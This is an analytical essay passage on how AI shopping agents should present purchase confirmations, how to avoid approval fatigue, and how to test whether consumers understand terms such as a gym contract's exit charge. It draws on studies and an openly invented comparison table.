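Even if the data is perfect, a person still has to see it. Unless a purchase uses AP2's mandates, UCP requires the agent to hand the checkout to a trusted screen, where the user reviews the details and places the order. In Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a checkout session starts when the user clicks "Buy now" or "Checkout on Google". Mastercard expects some later agents to buy without a second confirmation, for example by ordering groceries within an agreed budget or buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale.

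A confirmation screen is only as informative as its contents. "Fitness membership, $30 a month. Confirm?" would obtain the user's approval and repeat the agent's omissions. Software could instead fill a fixed template from the seller's data:

> You pay nothing if you cancel by the end of 9 January. After that, you pay $410 over 12 months. If you leave after three payments, you pay $275 in total.

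The button could read "Join for 12 months, $410". The same text would need to appear in the notification for the European Law Institute's right to object, under which silence counts as approval.

The main danger is approval fatigue, the habit of approving everything. Suppose an agent makes 30 purchases a month, 29 of them groceries and household goods and one a gym contract. If it asks about every purchase, the user will probably approve the gym contract as quickly as the rest. If it asks only about purchases that commit the user to future payments, the gym contract may be the only request that month.

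Warnings can cause the same fatigue. Shopify tells merchants that too many disclosures are safer than too few, since a missing one can bring legal trouble. This is sensible for each merchant, but a user whose screen fills with warnings about minor risks may overlook the one about the exit charge. UCP's ban on dismissing disclosures keeps them on the screen but doesn't ensure that users read them. Legislators could limit this treatment to a few disclosures, such as those about safety hazards and the main financial commitments.

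Different purchases can need different screens. CERRE recommends rules proportionate to risk, which would treat an agent that checks each step with its user differently from one that buys alone. The screen could also sensibly depend on how easily the purchase can be reversed, since a free trial that the agent will cancel by default needs less scrutiny than a 12-month contract.

### Testing what people understood

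A record of the screen shows what a user could have read. To find out what they understood, someone has to ask them.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tested its redesigned mortgage forms before lenders had to use them. It tried out drafts in interviews, revised them, and then compared the new forms with the old ones in a 2013 study of 858 people. Participants answered questions about sample loans with the forms in front of them, and those with the new forms answered 29% more questions correctly. Few disclosure rules have such strong evidence behind them. But the participants had been asked to study the forms, and a borrower at a real closing might sign them without doing so.

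AI explanations of legal documents have produced similar gains. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, tested 100 people on website privacy policies. Those with an AI assistant averaged 2.6 out of 3 for comprehension, against 1.8 for those without, and finished in 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8. This is encouraging, but the participants' task was to understand a policy, whereas someone buying a gym membership mainly wants to join a gym. An average score can also hide an expensive mistake. A user who knows the price and the trial length but not the exit charge would score two out of three and could still owe $135.

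A test for the fitness subscription should ask for consequences:

- "What would you pay in total if you left after three payments?" ($275)
- "When is the last time you can cancel without paying?" (the end of day 6)
- "How would you cancel?" (on the website)

Asking "Do you understand the terms?" would be much less useful, because a user who believes "you can cancel any time" would say yes. Users should answer in their own words, since a choice between $90 and $275 would reveal that there may be an extra charge.

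The tester could randomly assign people to four groups, each shown one of the following: the seller's page, the agent's message, the message with the seller's disclosure beside it, or the message followed by the template screen. Participants should believe that they are choosing a membership, with real money at stake if possible. They should answer the questions only after they decide, because earlier questions would prompt some of them to reread the terms. About 170 people per group would give the tester an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share who know the exit cost.

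Some questions that would spoil a test can be useful at checkout. Before a user makes a long commitment, the screen could ask them to estimate the cost of leaving after three months and then show the right figure. Someone who types $90 and then sees $275 learns that they had underestimated the cost, which they wouldn't have learned by clicking a confirm button. For a small purchase, such as a pack of batteries, the question would only irritate the user.

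In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the law professor Lauren Willis proposes that the law require firms to show, through independent testing, that enough of their customers understand the key facts of a transaction. Firms could choose how to achieve this. A gym that couldn't explain its exit charge, for example, might find it cheaper to drop the charge. The main difficulties are setting the pass mark, paying for the tests, and stopping firms from turning away customers who seem likely to fail.

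When a customer joins a gym through an agent, the regulator must also decide whether it is measuring the gym's failure or the agent's. It could question customers of several gyms who used several different agents. The invented figures below show the share of customers who knew what leaving early would cost.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gym 1 | 82% | 41% |
| Gym 2 | 79% | 38% |
| Gym 3 | 35% | 12% |

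Agent B's users know less at every gym, which suggests a problem with the agent. Gym 3's customers know less whichever agent they use, which suggests that the gym's terms or data are unclear. People who choose Agent B might differ from those who choose Agent A, so the regulator would need to compare similar customers or assign the agents at random. The regulator could then press Agent B's provider to improve its messages and require Gym 3 to rewrite its terms.
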